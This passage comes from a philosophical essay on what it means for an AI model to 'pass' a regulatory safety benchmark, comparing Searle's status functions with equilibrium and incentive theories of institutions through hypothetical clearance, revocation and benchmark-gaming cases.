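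In a similar AI case, OpenAI advertised its o3 model in December 2024 partly by citing its results on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI had funded the benchmark, and the two had agreed to keep their partnership quiet until the release. They had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train the model on the problems. Branford and Kraft present this as gaming, but they offer no evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, so the score may have been accurate. The better complaint concerns Epoch's standing, because readers took it for an independent examiner.

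Branford and Kraft themselves conclude that the authority of benchmarks "cannot be explained by measurement quality alone". They attribute the rest to prestige, money and power, which fits the economist's explanation better than Searle's.

### Doing without status words

In *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria*, Hindriks and Guala (2014) describe institutions as rules in equilibrium. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. On some American highways the limit is 65 miles per hour, but the police rarely stop anyone driving below 75, and most drivers stay under 75. Both drivers and police have reason to keep doing this, so the effective limit is about 75.

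Their main example is a simple form of property. Two people want the same piece of land. If both use it, they fight and get nothing, and if both hold back, they get 1 each. If only one uses it, that person gets 2 and the other gets 1. They can avoid fights by letting whoever came first use the land. If each comes first half the time, both average 1.5.

Hindriks and Guala then show how a status word can be added to a rule. The original rule is that whoever first occupies land has the right to its exclusive use. People can split it into two rules by introducing the word "property". Whoever first occupies land has it as property, and whoever has land as property has the right to its exclusive use. The word is convenient, but people could drop it and rejoin the two rules without changing what they do.

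The same operation works on a pass:

- *With the status word:* If the designated body finds a score below 1 per cent, the model is cleared. If a model is cleared, its developer may sell it.
- *Without it:* If the designated body finds a score below 1 per cent, the developer may sell the model.

Smit and Buekens try to do without rights as well. *Developing the Incentivized Action View of Institutional Reality*, which they wrote with du Plessis, defines each institutional object by what people have reason to do about it. Money is whatever people have reason to acquire for exchange, and someone owns a pen if others have reason not to interfere with their use of it. The reasons can be moral as well as selfish. On this view, there is no further fact about ownership for people to accept.

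"It passed" therefore has at least four translations:

| Vocabulary | What "it passed" means |
|---|---|
| Construct validity | The score is good evidence that the model will rarely give the public harmful replies |
| Hindriks and Guala | The body found a score below 1 per cent, and people follow the rule that the developer of such a model may sell it |
| Smit and colleagues | Inspectors have reason to leave the developer alone, and hospitals have reason to treat the model as fit to buy |
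| Searle | The body has given the model a status, which gives the developer a right to sell it |

### Void, or only uninformative?

Under the version of the 1 per cent rule that also requires an accurate, complete application, the honest but lucky developer has a valid clearance even though its score is misleading. Another developer's product has a second filter that makes it safer still, but the developer forgets to list the filter in its application. It therefore has no clearance, although its score is good evidence about the product.

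Construct validity can't explain this difference, because in each case the permission conflicts with the evidence. A follower of Messick could answer that officials shouldn't rely on the lucky score. That is good advice, but it doesn't determine whether the developer may sell the model now.

Hindriks and Guala can give a better answer by writing the extra condition into the rule, so that a developer may sell a model if it scored below 1 per cent *and* matches its application. A model with a hidden filter never met that condition, even if every inspector thought it had. This rule gives the same result as Searle's account without using the words "cleared" or "void".

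The incentive view has more trouble distinguishing a void clearance from a genuine one, because hospitals buy the model and inspectors leave it alone in either case until a journalist finds the hidden filter. Smit and colleagues can answer this because they treat legal definitions as commitments about where the state will use its power. On their view, calling a clearance void means that the state is committed to penalising every sale since the first day if it finds out about the filter.

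That reply works, but the commitment has to specify which sales were unlawful. Whether the sales were lawful also affects the incentives. Suppose a gamed pass earns a developer €20 million and detection brings a fine of €100 million. If the developer keeps its earnings, gaming pays whenever the chance of detection is below 20 per cent. If it must also hand them back because the sales were never lawful, the threshold falls to about 17 per cent. An economist can do either calculation, but which one applies depends on the law.

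### A good test that clears nobody

Construct validity can't explain why the university group's test clears nothing, since it may be a better test than the designated body's.

Here the incentive theorists explain more than Searle does. Inspectors and developers avoid clashes by relying on the same announcement, just as the two farmers rely on who came first. If either tester's announcement could settle whether a model may be sold, and the two disagreed, a developer might start selling a model that an inspector then tried to stop. A country therefore has reason to choose one body, even if others are equally good at testing. Searle's account describes the body's authority but doesn't explain why anyone would want to give it to only one body.

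Hindriks and Guala add that people must be able to represent the rule. Male speckled wood butterflies also settle disputes by who came first, since the one already in a patch of sunlight nearly always keeps it. But the butterflies can't decide to use a different rule, whereas a legislature can designate another testing body.

### Revoked at noon

If the body revokes a clearance at noon, the developer must stop selling at noon, even though the model and its score have not changed. Searle's account explains this easily, because the revocation is a Declaration that removes a right.

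Smit and Buekens, in *How to Do Things Without Words*, reply that a Declaration works by changing what people have reason to expect. When a dean adjourns a meeting, she makes it known that she will no longer enforce its rules or carry out decisions made afterwards. She could get the same effect by announcing those intentions directly. Likewise, the body could say that inspectors will stop all sales from noon. Smit and Buekens argue that if people know what they have reason to do, saying that they also accept a Declaration explains nothing more.

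But suppose the inspectors are on strike for a month and the developer knows it. Its practical incentives at 12:01 may be almost the same as before, yet it no longer has permission to sell. Searle makes a similar objection to Hindriks and Guala. The farmers in their example follow instructions to use the land or leave it alone, and a "right" appears in the summary of those instructions. Searle thinks no set of such instructions amounts to a right.

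If "may sell" meant only that inspectors don't intervene, the strike would clear every model in the country. But a court could still fine the developer later. Hindriks and Guala similarly concede that the highway's written limit remains 65 and that any adequate theory has to allow for this. In *Understanding institutions* (2015), they also say that their account should fit different theories of what makes rules binding. They can therefore keep the word "may", but then they have removed the status word and kept the deontic power.

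Smit and colleagues can count the developer's belief that it ought to obey as an incentive. This explains the duty of a conscientious developer, but a cynical one seems to have the same duty without that belief. Their view does better if inspectors, courts and customers all ignore the rule permanently. A French law of 1799 forbade women to wear trousers, and ministers were still proposing to repeal it in 2010, long after anyone had tried to enforce it. It is hard to see what duty the law still imposed by then.

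### What would show that status matters?

Searle's account would be worth using if it led to a prediction or a design choice that people would miss by thinking only about measurement and incentives. Construct validity helps evaluators estimate how misleading a score is, and incentives help predict who will game it, but Searle's theory doesn't help estimate the size of either problem.

Searle's account does predict that discrediting a test will not cancel the passes that depend on it. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examines HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and points out that it can measure a general tendency to refuse them only if such a tendency exists. If no such tendency exists, better scoring will not make HarmBench a valid measure of it, but a clearance based on HarmBench would still be in force.

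The benchmark reviews show how easy it is to overlook what should happen to a certificate when the model's version changes. Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations and Yu and colleagues make ten, but neither team addresses this. Yu and colleagues do want evaluators to record the exact version they tested, so that others can repeat the work. Both teams were writing about benchmarks, so the omission is no failing, but a country that relied only on their advice could have an excellent test and still issue certificates that cover untested products.

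An experiment could separate the explanations more sharply. Researchers could give purchasing staff the same test report, tell half of them that the model's clearance had lapsed over an unpaid fee, and assure everyone that nobody would check their decisions. If the staff who heard about the lapse bought the model less often, neither the information in the report nor fear of punishment would easily explain the difference. Smit and colleagues could still attribute it to a moral belief about following rules, so the result would count against a narrow theory of incentives more than against theirs.

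Lawyers distinguished void certificates from misleading ones without Searle's account, and a rule about sales that keeps the word "may" can serve most of the same purposes as his formula. Hodgson (2015) argues in *On defining institutions* that defining institutions is a different task from analysing them, and that outcomes such as equilibria make poor definitions. Following this distinction, a regulator can use Searle's terms to specify what a pass is and an economist's to work out what people will do to get one.

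Status words are also useful because they reduce the number of rules a country needs, as the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross explained in the 1950s with the example of ownership. Suppose a model can become cleared in three ways, and clearance has four consequences, for sales, hospital purchasing, insurance and inspections. With the word "cleared", the country needs seven rules, one for each route and each consequence, instead of twelve, one for each combination. If legislators discover a loophole in one route, they can close it in one place instead of four.

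The same convenience makes a gamed pass more valuable. A developer that gets its model cleared by a trick receives all four consequences, including those that other officials added later without looking at the test. If an insurer starts to offer discounts for cleared models, developers have one more reason to game the test, even though the discount itself doesn't make the test less accurate.
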